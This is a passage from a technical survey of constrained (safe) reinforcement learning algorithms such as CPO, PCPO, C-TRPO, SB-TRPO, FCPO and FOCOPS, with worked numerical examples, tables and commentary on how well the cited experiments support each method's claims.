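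Achiam and colleagues describe the line search as enforcing the sampled constraints. If the current policy is over the limit, that rule, applied literally, could reject every shortened step. For example, half of the step (0.173, −0.10) would leave the cost 0.05 above the limit. OmniSafe's line search instead requires that the surrogate cost not rise if the current policy is over the limit, and otherwise that it rise by no more than the gap between the current cost and the limit. It also allows a divergence of up to 1.5 times the target and, in some cases, requires that the surrogate return not fall.

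Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues ran CPO with and without the line search at δ = 0.01 in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). Without the line search, reward varied widely, especially for the point mass on the circle, but the policies came within the limit slightly sooner. They attribute the difference to the shorter steps that the line search usually takes, and suspect that it matters less when δ is smaller.

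### Cost shaping

Even with a line search, the new policy's cost can exceed d. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin by constraining a larger cost:

C⁺ = C + Δ

The addition Δ is never negative, so keeping C⁺ within the limit also keeps the true cost C within it. In the experiments, Δ was the estimated chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 20 time steps for the ant and the humanoid, or 5 for the point mass. A small separate network, trained further at each iteration, produced this estimate, which was also used in the fixed-penalty test.

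An ant inside the safe strip with a 30 per cent chance of leaving it soon would incur a shaped cost of 0.3. The original cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the strip, while the shaped cost rises gradually as the ant approaches the edge, which gives the algorithm information about danger before a violation occurs.

The size of the margin depends on the quality of the predictions and the weight the designer gives them. Achiam and colleagues used a weight of 1 in the Circle tasks but only 0.01 when the ant gathered apples. They used no shaping when the point mass gathered apples, because those runs lasted only 15 steps.

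### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in simulation on two tasks, Circle and Gather. They trained a point mass, an ant and a simple humanoid on Circle, but only the point mass and the ant on Gather. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point mass had two apples and eight bombs, and the cost limit of 0.1 allowed it about one bomb in every ten runs. The ant had eight of each, and falling over ended its run and lost it 10 points.

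"Constrained Policy Optimization" ran each experiment with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots. The baselines were unconstrained TRPO and the primal-dual method. TRPO broke the limit in every combination, which confirmed that the constraint mattered.

CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit in all five combinations and then held it close to that level. For the point mass, cost followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout it. CPO controlled cost better without lowering reward.

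These curves show the shaped cost C⁺ in every combination except Point-Gather, because CPO constrained that cost. A separate comparison measured the true cost for the ant on both tasks, with and without shaping. Shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO came close to the limit but did not reliably meet it. Together with Point-Gather, the published results on true cost cover three of the five combinations.

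The comparison with the primal-dual method is now dated, because later work improved how such methods adjust ν. When Achiam reprinted the experiments in his thesis, he added that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis". By then, he and his collaborators had built Safety Gym, a larger set of test tasks, and had found limitations of CPO on those tasks.

### Taking the reward step first

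Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), which Yang and colleagues proposed, splits the update in two. It takes the full TRPO step for reward, ignoring cost. If the result breaks the limit, PCPO replaces it with the closest policy that meets the linear approximation of the limit:

x = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g − max(0, (√(2δ/q) r + c)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b

The matrix L defines what "closest" means. If L = H, distance is approximate KL divergence, and if L is the identity matrix, it is the L² distance between parameters. The cost gradient b must include the factor 1/(1 − γ), which Yang and colleagues omit when they state the problem but use in their proof.

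PCPO enforces feasibility only after the reward step, which Belouadah and colleagues describe as its drawback. However, the agent never acts with the intermediate policy, so this order does not by itself expose anyone to harm.

In the example with c = −0.1, the reward step is (0.12, 0.16), and the projection lowers its second entry to 0.10. The resulting step, (0.12, 0.10), gains 0.76, compared with 0.92 for CPO. PCPO gains less because it reduces the second parameter's change without using the freed distance to move the first parameter further. The two projections agree here because H is the identity matrix. If its off-diagonal entries were 0.5, the KL projection would also raise the first parameter by half as much as it lowered the second.

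The table shows how the steps change with the current policy's cost, for the same g, b, H and δ.

| Cost relative to the limit, c | CPO step | Predicted reward change | PCPO step | Predicted reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | (0.12, 0.16) | 1.00 | (0.12, 0.16) | 1.00 |
| −0.1 | (0.173, 0.10) | 0.92 | (0.12, 0.10) | 0.76 |
| 0 | (0.20, 0) | 0.60 | (0.12, 0) | 0.36 |
| +0.1 | (0.173, −0.10) | 0.12 | (0.12, −0.10) | −0.04 |
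| +0.3 | (0, −0.20) | −0.80 | (0.12, −0.30) | −0.84 |

Whenever PCPO's step lies inside the trust region, CPO's predicted reward is at least as high, because CPO finds the best step that meets both constraints. The methods differ more fundamentally in the last row, where PCPO reaches the predicted limit in one update, but with an approximate divergence of 0.052, more than two and a half times δ. This can happen because the trust region restricts only the reward step, not the projection.

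Yang and colleagues prove that if the current policy is feasible, PCPO with the KL projection has the same worst-case bounds on reward and cost as CPO. If the policy is over the limit, δ in those bounds becomes δ + c²/(2s). In the example with c = +0.3, this raises the value from 0.02 to 0.065. The possible error is then 1.8 times as large for the same largest average advantage. The proofs assume that the set of feasible policies is convex, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice.

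Yang and colleagues also studied where the two versions of PCPO stop on the boundary of the feasible set. With the KL projection, PCPO stops when g is a nonnegative multiple of b. This is also the condition for a local solution of the original constrained problem, where any small change that raises reward must also raise cost. With the L² projection, PCPO stops when H⁻¹g is a multiple of b, which is generally a different point, so it can stop where reward could still rise without raising cost. The KL version is not always better, though. In a two-variable example they give, it gets stuck at a local optimum while the L² version keeps improving.

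### What the PCPO experiments measured

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on Circle and Gather, with point mass and ant agents, and on two traffic tasks, Grid and Bottleneck. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights and should not keep any light red for more than 7 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it steers autonomous vehicles through a merge and should not hold human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. They ran each experiment five times.

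In the reported experiments, PCPO averaged about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods. With the point mass, it had 66 times less violation than CPO on Circle and 15 times less on Gather for the same improvement in reward. PCPO also outperformed CPO with only 1 per cent of the usual data for each update.

The settings help explain the size of these differences. Yang and colleagues left out cost shaping and used δ = 0.0001 for every method, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to the square root of δ, so each step lowered cost by about a tenth as much as it would have at the original setting. PCPO's projection is not limited by δ in this way.

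In the worked example, if δ falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 and c is +0.3, CPO needs about 15 updates to return to the limit, assuming the gradients stay the same. PCPO needs one, but the divergence of that update is about 225 times δ. The experiments are good evidence that PCPO recovers faster when the trust region is very small. They do not show how the two methods compare when each uses its best δ and CPO uses its safety margin.

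The L² projection generally violated the constraints less, while the KL projection improved reward more steadily. Yang and colleagues suggest that H is hard to estimate for large policies, so multiplying the cost gradient by H⁻¹ can point the correction in a bad direction.

The clearest example was Grid, where PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores cost altogether. Yang and colleagues traced the problem to the conjugate gradient method. H was ill-conditioned, so some changes to the parameters affected the policy far more than others, and 10 iterations were too few to compute H⁻¹b accurately. Using 20 iterations reduced both the error in the direction and the constraint violations.

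## When the approximated step breaks the limit

CPO's step meets the cost limit under its approximation, but the resulting policy can still exceed the limit. This happens because the current cost, the gradients g and b, and the Fisher matrix H are estimates, and because the step treats cost as linear in the parameters. A shorter step reduces some of these errors more than others.

### Noise, curvature and inexact inversion

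Sampling noise affects the estimate of the current policy's cost. A batch of 100,000 steps in Ant-Circle contains about 200 runs. If the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 10, the average over the batch has a standard error of 0.7, while the cost limit is 10. A shorter step does not reduce this error, because the error is present before the policy changes. Noise in the cost gradient b matters less for short steps, because its effect on the predicted cost is proportional to the length of the step.

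The error from curvature shrinks faster than the predicted change in cost as the step gets shorter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) bound the error of a linear prediction by half the largest curvature along the step times the squared length of the step. The predicted change shrinks only in proportion to the step, as Belouadah and colleagues point out. Halving the step therefore halves the predicted change and cuts the error bound to at most a quarter.

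Dai and colleagues also found that CPO's surrogate predicts discounted cost over an endless run, whereas most benchmarks add up undiscounted cost over a finite one. In a simple task where the agent moves along a line and its cost depends only on its position, the surrogate's error was sometimes larger than the change in cost it was meant to predict. Their alternative differentiates the cost of whole runs, which requires either a differentiable simulator or a learned model of the environment.

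Inexact inversion of H can distort both the direction of the step and the choice between an ordinary step and recovery. The line search cannot correct the direction, because it only shortens the step. Wagner and colleagues call the exact solution numerically fragile when H is large or ill-conditioned. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, with H the identity matrix, g = (3, 4), b = (0, 1) and δ = 0.02, a small error can trigger recovery when it isn't needed. If the policy is 0.19 above the limit, c²/s is 0.0361, which is below 2δ = 0.04, so a feasible step exists. If the solver makes s 10 per cent too small, c²/s becomes 0.0401 and the algorithm switches to recovery.

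### Critics that underestimate cost

Choosing the action with the lowest of several noisy cost estimates introduces a downward bias, so the critic's errors don't average out. Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 6, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 or 7, independently of the other. The lower estimate is 5 three times out of four and averages 5.5. An algorithm that always picks the action with the lower estimate therefore underestimates its cost by 0.5 on average.

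Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that the critic's underestimation of costs is a key cause of violations during training. When a policy exceeds the limit, its updates favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic's low predictions for later states then become training targets for earlier states, which spreads the error. Their formal argument shows how the bias carries over to the next policy, but not that it must arise, because it assumes that the critic's estimates are already too low for the policy that the true costs would have produced.

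They provide more direct evidence by comparing the critic's prediction with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low across several environments for both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues.

A constant error in the value estimates would hardly affect CPO's cost advantages, because it nearly cancels when the algorithm subtracts one value from another. Errors that are larger in dangerous states cause the harm, because they make those states look safer than they are compared with others.

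Gao and colleagues correct the bias with Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which works as follows:

- It stores the unsafe states that the previous policy encountered, after compressing each one with a random projection.
- For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and gives each a score between 0 and 1, with closer states scoring higher.
- The square root of the total score, after normalisation, becomes an extra cost in the critic's training target.

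A state that resembles many past accidents gets a higher predicted cost. The trust region keeps the new policy close to the one that filled the memory, so the stored states stay relevant.

Too much extra cost would make the agent needlessly cautious, so MICE adjusts the weight on that extra cost. It compares the critic's predictions with the costs of sampled runs, raising the weight if the predictions are too low and lowering it if they are too high. Another factor shrinks the weight towards zero as training goes on. The estimates then converge to the true optimal costs if the sets of states and actions are finite, the values are stored in a table, and every entry is visited infinitely often.

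The worst-case bound on the new policy's cost is lower than CPO's by the expected discounted total of the extra cost. This difference acts like the safety margin CPO gets from cost shaping, but is concentrated where earlier policies ran into danger. It shrinks as the weight does.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds for each method. MICE greatly reduced violations while achieving similar or higher reward than the baselines in most tasks, and the critic's bias moved close to zero. When they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every cost estimate is therefore not enough, which fits the view that the uneven errors cause the problem.

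The same problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that underestimates cost can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit. The paper's method trains several cost critics and estimates cost as their average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This makes the safety check stricter where the critics disagree, but leaves fewer policies to choose from.

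### Why CPO overshoots

CPO adjusts a step only when it would cross the limit. In the two-parameter example, a policy 0.3 below the limit takes the full TRPO step, (0.12, 0.16). The next step uses all of the remaining 0.14, so the predicted cost is exactly at the limit, with no margin for error. If errors are equally likely in either direction, about half the policies predicted to land on the limit end up above it.

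According to Milosevic and colleagues, CPO oscillates around the limit and overshoots it because its estimates of the cost advantage are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the boundary.

Errors that always have the same sign produce a steady excess over the limit instead of an oscillation. Suppose changing the first parameter by x also adds x² to the true cost, because the new policy visits different states. The cost gradient at the current policy is still (0, 1), so the linear approximation leaves out the extra cost, as does the line search.

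Starting 0.1 below the limit, CPO takes the step (0.173, 0.10) and ends up 0.03 above it. The next step is meant to remove that 0.03, but it adds 0.039 that the linear approximation misses. If later updates have the same gradients and the same error, the cost stays about 0.04 above the limit, because each step corrects the previous excess and creates a new one of nearly the same size.

### A barrier inside the trust region

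Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), the method that Milosevic and colleagues proposed, makes the limit affect every step. Let m = d − J_C(π) be the current policy's margin, the amount by which its cost is below the limit, and let m′ be the new policy's margin. C-TRPO replaces the KL divergence with

D = KL + β [φ(m) − φ(m′) − φ′(m′)(m − m′)]

The function φ (phi) is convex and becomes infinitely steep as its argument falls to zero. The bracketed term is the height of φ at m above its tangent at m′, and β (beta) sets the weight of this barrier. Milosevic and colleagues suggest −ln x and x ln x for φ, and used x ln x because it performed better in their experiments. The slope of both functions goes to minus infinity near zero, although the paper states the condition as plus infinity.

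With φ(x) = x ln x, the bracket equals m ln(m/m′) − m + m′. For a policy with a margin of 0.1, the barrier is 0.019 if the new margin is 0.05, 0.14 if it is 0.01, and 0.36 if it is 0.001. The barrier grows without bound as the new margin approaches zero, so the region D ≤ δ contains only safe policies for any δ. An algorithm that started with a safe policy and solved this problem exactly would never break the limit.

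The exact problem requires the true cost of a policy that has not yet run. C-TRPO instead predicts m′ with the cost surrogate and then makes the usual Taylor approximations. The barrier adds one term to the Fisher matrix:

H + β φ″(m) b bᵀ

Each entry of b bᵀ is the product of two entries of b, so the new term increases the measured distance only for parameter changes that alter the cost. If φ(x) = x ln x, then φ″(m) = 1/m, which is 10 at a margin of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. C-TRPO then takes an ordinary TRPO step with this matrix in place of H. The method has no separate cost constraint, and Milosevic and colleagues report that it needs no more computation than CPO.

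In the two-parameter example with a margin of 0.1 and β = 1, the matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 11. The step is (0.186, 0.022), which gains 0.65 in reward and uses about a fifth of the margin. CPO gains 0.92 but uses the whole margin. The table compares the two methods at other margins.

| Margin | CPO step | Predicted gain | C-TRPO step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.12, 0.16) | 1.00 | (0.146, 0.097) | 0.82 |
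| 0.1 | (0.173, 0.10) | 0.92 | (0.186, 0.022) | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | (0.200, 0.01) | 0.64 | (0.198, 0.003) | 0.61 |

C-TRPO's step also has the form H⁻¹(g − νb)/η, with a cost multiplier of

ν = kr/(1 + ks), where k = βφ″(m)

The barrier's ν is 2, 3.64 and 3.96 at margins of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, approaching r/s = 4, the value at which the step leaves cost unchanged. CPO's ν is 0 at every margin above 0.16, then rises to 2.27 at 0.1 and 3.85 at 0.01. The barrier therefore makes the cost multiplier rise gradually as the margin shrinks, instead of staying at 0 until the margin is small.

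A drawback of the barrier is that the added term penalises any change in cost, including a reduction. If g were (3, −4), the direction that raises reward would also lower cost. CPO would take the full step (0.12, −0.16) and gain 1.00 in reward, while C-TRPO with a margin of 0.1 would take (0.186, −0.022) and gain 0.65.

The right β also depends on the units of cost. Multiplying every cost and the limit by 10 multiplies the added term by 10 if the term uses x ln x, but would leave it unchanged if it used −ln x. Milosevic and colleagues used β = 1 in all their experiments and found that larger values began to reduce reward.

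### What the practical version guarantees

The surrogate barrier is weaker than the ideal one because it swaps the order of the two margins. With x ln x, its value at the limit is therefore only m, not infinity. At a margin of 0.1, this value is still large enough to keep policies at the limit outside a trust region of δ = 0.02. At a margin of 0.01, policies whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit can be inside the trust region. C-TRPO excludes policies with a predicted cost above the limit by assigning them an infinite divergence, but a policy's true cost can still differ from its predicted cost.

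The worst-case bound on the new cost is the predicted cost plus an allowance like CPO's, but with δ reduced by β times the barrier. In the example, this lowers δ from 0.02 to about 0.0175, which shrinks the allowance by less than 7 per cent. Most of the protection comes from the 0.078 of margin that the step leaves unused.

With the hidden cost of x² from the earlier illustration, C-TRPO's barrier delays the violation and makes it smaller but does not prevent it. C-TRPO starts 0.1 below the limit, is still 0.043 below it after one update, and is 0.005 above it after the second. CPO was already 0.03 above the limit after its first update.

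Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, keeps a safe policy safe throughout training. The proof assumes a finite problem and a network flexible enough to represent every policy. Under these conditions, the policy's reward also converges to the best that any safe policy can achieve. The barrier does not shift the final solution, whereas a permanent penalty on the reward can. These results do not cover steps of finite length computed from samples.

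They also prove that C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's as β goes to 0. As β shrinks, the new policy may come closer to the limit, and the allowed region grows to fill the interior of CPO's. This result holds for the surrogate problem before the Taylor approximation. In the practical step, the added term vanishes as β goes to 0, which leaves the TRPO step (0.12, 0.16). The line search would then have to shorten that step to (0.075, 0.10) or less to stay within a margin of 0.1. The gain would be at most 0.63, compared with CPO's 0.92.

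If the policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO takes the same recovery steps as CPO. It continues them until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit, 80 per cent in the experiments, and then resumes maximizing reward. This gap between the thresholds for starting and ending recovery is called hysteresis. If recovery ended as soon as the cost reached the limit, there would be almost no margin, so the added term would be very large and the policy could get stuck there.

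This rule accounts for part of C-TRPO's improvement. When Milosevic and colleagues added it to CPO, CPO became safer, but C-TRPO without the rule still had lower cost regret. C-TRPO also remains sensitive to its critic. When the researchers added random noise to the cost values in a task with a running ant, cost regret increased with the amount of noise.

### How recovery can lock in a poor reward

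C-TRPO keeps CPO's recovery step. Wagner and colleagues give a small deterministic example in which recovery permanently reduces reward when the cost limit is zero.

The agent starts in state s₀. There, action a leads to state s₁, which gives a reward of 1, and action b leads to no reward and no harm. In s₁, action a causes harm and action b is safe. The best policy chooses a in s₀ and b in s₁. Its cost is zero, and its return is γ because the reward arrives one step after the start.

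Suppose the initial policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both states. Its expected cost is proportional to the probability of entering s₁ times the probability of choosing the harmful action there. No update can reduce either probability to zero, because the KL divergence from the current policy would be infinite. The cost therefore stays above the limit of zero, so CPO takes a recovery step at every update.

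These steps can never increase the probability of entering s₁. For any policy that increased it, another policy would keep the old probability and behave the same once in s₁. This second policy would have a lower cost and a smaller divergence, so recovery would select it instead. The return can therefore never exceed γ/2.

The outcome is worse than that bound suggests. With very short recovery steps and γ close to 1, the probability of entering s₁ falls to about one third while the probability of harm there goes to zero. No later update raises the probability of entering s₁, even though doing so is then almost free of risk. C-TRPO has the same problem because a limit of zero leaves it no margin, so it stays in recovery.

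### Asking for part of the possible reduction

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), the method that Wagner and colleagues propose, removes the separate recovery step. Let c* be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. The update is

maximise J_R(π′) subject to J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) − β (J_C(π) − c*) and KL ≤ δ

Here β is the required share of the largest possible cost reduction and is unrelated to C-TRPO's barrier. The policy with the lowest cost meets this requirement, so the problem always has a solution. With β = 1, the update matches CPO with a cost limit of zero, including its recovery steps. With a smaller β, the agent in the example can use part of its KL budget to make s₁ safer without having to avoid that state.

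Wagner and colleagues prove that if the problem is finite and every update is solved exactly, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value for any β above 0. If β is also below 1, the reward converges to the best value among policies with that lowest cost.

In the proof for cost, no update can raise the cost, so it must settle at some level. If that level were above the minimum, mixing the current policy with a better one would lower the cost within the trust region. The required share of that reduction would then push the cost below the level where it settled, which is a contradiction.

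The proof for reward also uses a mixture. If the reward settled too low, the algorithm could mix a share β of a better policy with 1 − β of the current one. This mixture meets the cost requirement and earns more. Because it keeps part of the current policy, its divergence stays bounded even where the better policy never takes an action that the current one occasionally takes. The argument fails if β = 1, because none of the current policy remains, and the example with s₀ and s₁ shows that this failure is unavoidable. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to determine how much harm occurs before convergence.

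The practical algorithm makes the usual Taylor approximations but does not solve the resulting problem exactly. It computes the TRPO step for reward, x_R, and the recovery step for cost, x_C, and then mixes them:

x = (1 − μ) x_R + μ x_C

It chooses the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that gives the required cost reduction. Both steps lie within the elliptical trust region, so every point on the line between them does too.

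In the two-parameter example, x_R is (0.12, 0.16) and x_C is (0, −0.2). The largest possible cost reduction is 0.2, so β = 0.75, the value used in the experiments, requires a reduction of 0.15. Achieving this reduction requires μ = 0.861, which gives the step (0.017, −0.15) and lowers reward by 0.55. Pure recovery would lower it by 0.80, and the exact solution by only 0.20.

| Required share β | Mixed step | Reward change | Exact step | Reward change |
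|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.033, −0.10) | −0.30 | (0.173, −0.10) | +0.12 |
| 0.75 | (0.017, −0.15) | −0.55 | (0.132, −0.15) | −0.20 |
| 1 | (0, −0.20) | −0.80 | (0, −0.20) | −0.80 |

The mixed step gains less reward than the exact step because it follows a straight line through the inside of the trust region, while the exact step lies on the edge. At β = 0.75, the mixed step's approximate divergence is only 0.011, below the limit of 0.02.

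Wagner and colleagues justify the mixture on the grounds that the exact solution is numerically fragile. However, x_R and x_C are rescaled versions of H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, so the algorithm still solves the same two linear systems as CPO. The mixture avoids the delicate formulas that combine the two results, but the errors in those results remain.

The practical step also has a weaker guarantee than the ideal update. It lowers cost if it is short enough, the gradients are exact, and the cost gradient is not zero. Reward is guaranteed not to fall only if the recovery step does not itself lower reward. The recovery step does lower reward in the two-parameter example, so the guarantee for reward does not apply there.

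Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient on a task where a simulated car drives in a circle. With a cost limit of zero, most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at about 90 degrees or more, which suggests that both methods were in recovery for much of training. Most SB-TRPO updates were at 60 to 70 degrees, so they also moved towards higher reward.

Belouadah and colleagues use a similar idea in CSPO, but they require the step to remove a fraction of the violation rather than achieve a fraction of the largest reduction the trust region allows. This works with a positive limit, which SB-TRPO does not directly support, but the target can be unreachable. If the policy in the example were 1.0 above the limit, removing a quarter of the violation would require a reduction of 0.25, but the trust region allows only 0.2.

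### Penalising only the excess

Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO) combines a penalty with a trust region so that a policy can start far above the limit. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve a problem equivalent to

maximise L_R(π′) − σ max(0, L_C(π′) − d) subject to KL ≤ δ

The penalty coefficient σ applies only to predicted cost above the limit. Every policy in the trust region is a valid candidate, so a solution exists from any starting point and the algorithm needs no recovery step.

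In the earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, penalising only the excess over ε works, although penalising the whole cost did not. With ε = 0.5 and a penalty of σ max(0, sin x − 0.5), the minimum is exactly at sin x = 0.5 for every σ above about 1.73.

Sun and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if σ is at least as large as the optimal cost multiplier. When a policy is a table of action probabilities, the surrogates are linear and this condition is enough, but it may not be enough for a neural network. In the cosine example, the multiplier at the solution is about 0.58, yet a σ of 1 still puts the minimum at x = π/2, which violates the constraint.

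In the two-parameter example, a policy 0.3 above the limit cannot return to the limit in one update. With σ = 10, the penalised step is (0.089, −0.179), which removes more than half of the excess but lowers reward by 0.45. With σ = 5, the step is (0.190, −0.063), which removes much less of the excess but raises reward by 0.32. If σ is below 4, the step increases cost even though the policy is already over the limit. As σ grows, the step approaches CPO's recovery step.

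When the limit is barely reachable, σ must be larger to match CPO. At 0.19 above the limit, CPO's multiplier is 13.1, so a σ below 13.1 removes only part of the excess.

A finite σ also avoids the trap in the example with s₀ and s₁. If harm has a cost of 1 and γ is close to 1, the update starts to raise the probability of entering s₁ once the probability of harm there falls below 1/σ, which is 0.1 for σ = 10.

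Sun and colleagues prove their strongest guarantee for a version that adds the worst-case surrogate errors to both reward and cost. If σ is large enough, violations never increase between updates, and a policy that meets the limit keeps meeting it while its reward improves. To allow longer steps, they replace the error terms with a KL limit, as CPO does. The new policy's cost is then at most d, plus any remaining predicted excess, plus the same allowance as in CPO. This bound no longer guarantees that violations shrink at every update.

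FCPO solves the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits it into three simpler updates. One improves the policy using the current weight on cost, one recalculates how far the predicted cost is from the limit, and one adjusts a stored cost multiplier. Sun and colleagues observe that the effective weight on cost combines accumulated error, current error and predicted change, much like the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues.

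The update formulas also keep the stored multiplier between 0 and the penalty coefficient σ. This helps explain why results changed little when Sun and colleagues set σ to 5, 10, 20 or 40. Once σ is above the multiplier that a task needs, raising σ further has little effect.

The practical version uses the clipping rule of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular successor to TRPO, instead of enforcing the KL limit directly. Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value, and training on a batch stops early if the divergence exceeds the limit. This avoids the Fisher matrix and the errors from inverting it, but controls the size of each policy change less tightly.

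Sun and colleagues compared FCPO with CPO and three other methods on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO had the highest average reward in all eight and met the limit in six, while CPO met it in four. In the two tasks where FCPO exceeded the limit, a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and FCPO's average costs were 29.8 and 31.4.

These figures come from models trained with one fixed random seed and evaluated with ten others, so their spread does not show how much the results vary between training runs. For one of the circle tasks, the table lists identical rewards, costs and standard deviations for CPO and P3O, another penalty method, probably because of a copying error. The comparison does not test unsafe starting policies separately, so it offers little direct evidence on the problem FCPO was designed to solve.

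## First-order methods that solve for action probabilities before parameters

CPO and its successors search for the best change in the network's parameters. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) starts with the action probabilities instead. Its method, FOCOPS, finds the probabilities that would solve CPO's trust region problem if no network had to produce them, then trains the network towards those probabilities using only gradients.

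### Two meanings of "first-order"

"First-order" can describe an approximation or an optimiser. CPO's Taylor approximations of reward and cost are first-order because they are linear. A first-order optimiser takes small steps along the gradient, recalculating it after each one, and never uses second derivatives. Researchers call CPO a second-order method because its step requires the Fisher matrix H. FOCOPS uses a first-order optimiser and does not linearise the surrogates.

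Descriptions of FOCOPS conflict on whether it uses Taylor approximations. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CVPO, groups FOCOPS with CPO and PCPO as methods that use low-order Taylor expansions to solve for the multipliers efficiently. Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error in CPO: sampled data, Taylor approximations and the inexact inversion of H. They say that FOCOPS eliminates the last two.

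FOCOPS avoids Taylor approximations in its policy update, because its formula for the best action probabilities is exact and training uses the actual KL divergence. However, gradient descent adds error because it stops after a limited number of steps. FOCOPS also relies on the same surrogates as CPO, so it still ignores changes in the states that the policy visits.

The description by Liu and colleagues has some basis in how FOCOPS treats the cost multiplier ν, although FOCOPS does not solve for ν. It adjusts ν as if the new policy's average cost advantage were zero, as it is for the current policy. This amounts to a zeroth-order Taylor approximation, which omits the slope. Elsewhere in the same paper, Liu and colleagues list FOCOPS among the primal-dual methods, which describes this rule better.

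### The best probabilities in closed form

A non-parametric policy is a separate list of action probabilities for each state, with no network connecting the states. CPO's trust region problem is convex for such policies. The surrogate reward and cost are linear in the new probabilities, because they multiply each one by a fixed advantage, and the KL divergence is convex in them. The same problem is generally not convex in a network's parameters θ, because the probabilities depend nonlinearly on θ.

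In this kind of convex problem, the right multipliers give the exact solution. Zhang and colleagues prove this assuming the current policy is feasible. The proof would also work if the current policy exceeded the limit, as long as some feasible policy lay strictly inside the trust region.

For given multipliers ν and η, the problem splits into a separate one for each state, which is to choose probabilities π′ that maximise

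Σ π′(a|s) [A_R(s, a) − νA_C(s, a) − η ln(π′(a|s)/π(a|s))]

The first two terms in the bracket are the combined advantage, and the third charges a price of η for moving away from the current policy. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the bracket must have the same value for every action. Solving for π′ gives the target policy:

π*(a|s) = π(a|s) exp((A_R(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/η) / Z(s)

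Z(s) makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1. The formula multiplies each action's probability under the current policy by a weight that grows exponentially with the action's combined advantage. As the temperature η approaches 0, the target puts all its probability on the action with the highest combined advantage, and as η grows, the target approaches the current policy.

Action values Q can replace the advantages in this formula because V(s) is the same for every action and cancels when Z(s) rescales the probabilities. CVPO uses the formula with Q.

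The right multipliers are the nonnegative values of η and ν that minimise

ηδ + ν(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π)) + η E[ln Z(s)], with s ~ ρ_π

As in CPO, the problem therefore has two unknowns instead of a very large number. Z(s) is difficult to compute because it is a sum over all actions, or an integral if the actions are continuous.

### An example with three actions

Suppose a run consists of a single choice among three actions, and the current policy assigns each action equal probability. The actions have rewards Q_R = (1, 0.8, 0) and costs Q_C = (1, 0.2, 0). The first action has the highest reward, but the second has four fifths of that reward at a fifth of the cost.

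With ν = 1, the combined values are (0, 0.6, 0). With η = 0.5, the weights are 1, e^1.2 = 3.32 and 1. Dividing them by their sum, 5.32, gives probabilities of 0.188, 0.624 and 0.188. The table compares this target with three other policies.

| Policy | Action probabilities | Reward | Cost | KL from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
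| Target with ν = 0, η = 0.5 | (0.554, 0.371, 0.075) | 0.851 | 0.628 | 0.209 |
| Target with ν = 1, η = 0.5 | (0.188, 0.624, 0.188) | 0.687 | 0.313 | 0.176 |
| Target with ν = 1, η = 1.5 | (0.286, 0.427, 0.286) | 0.628 | 0.372 | 0.019 |

When the weight on cost is 0, the target favours the first action and cost rises by more than half. When the weight is 1, the target favours the second action, so reward rises and cost falls. If the temperature is tripled, the target still favours the same action, but the change is much smaller.

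Each target is the exact solution of some constrained problem. For example, no policy with a cost of at most 0.313 and a divergence of at most 0.176 earns more than 0.687. But a designer who fixes the multipliers η and ν learns these two limits only afterwards. If the designer sets the limits in advance, the algorithm has to solve for the multipliers.

### Fitting the network without computing the target

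FOCOPS trains the network to minimise KL(π_θ‖π*), averaged over the sampled states. CVPO measures the divergence in the opposite direction. Substituting the formula for π* gives, in each state,

KL(π_θ‖π*) = KL(π_θ‖π) − E[A_R − νA_C]/η + ln Z(s), with a ~ π_θ

The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect the gradient and FOCOPS never needs to compute Z(s). FOCOPS estimates the middle term by reweighting data from the current policy.

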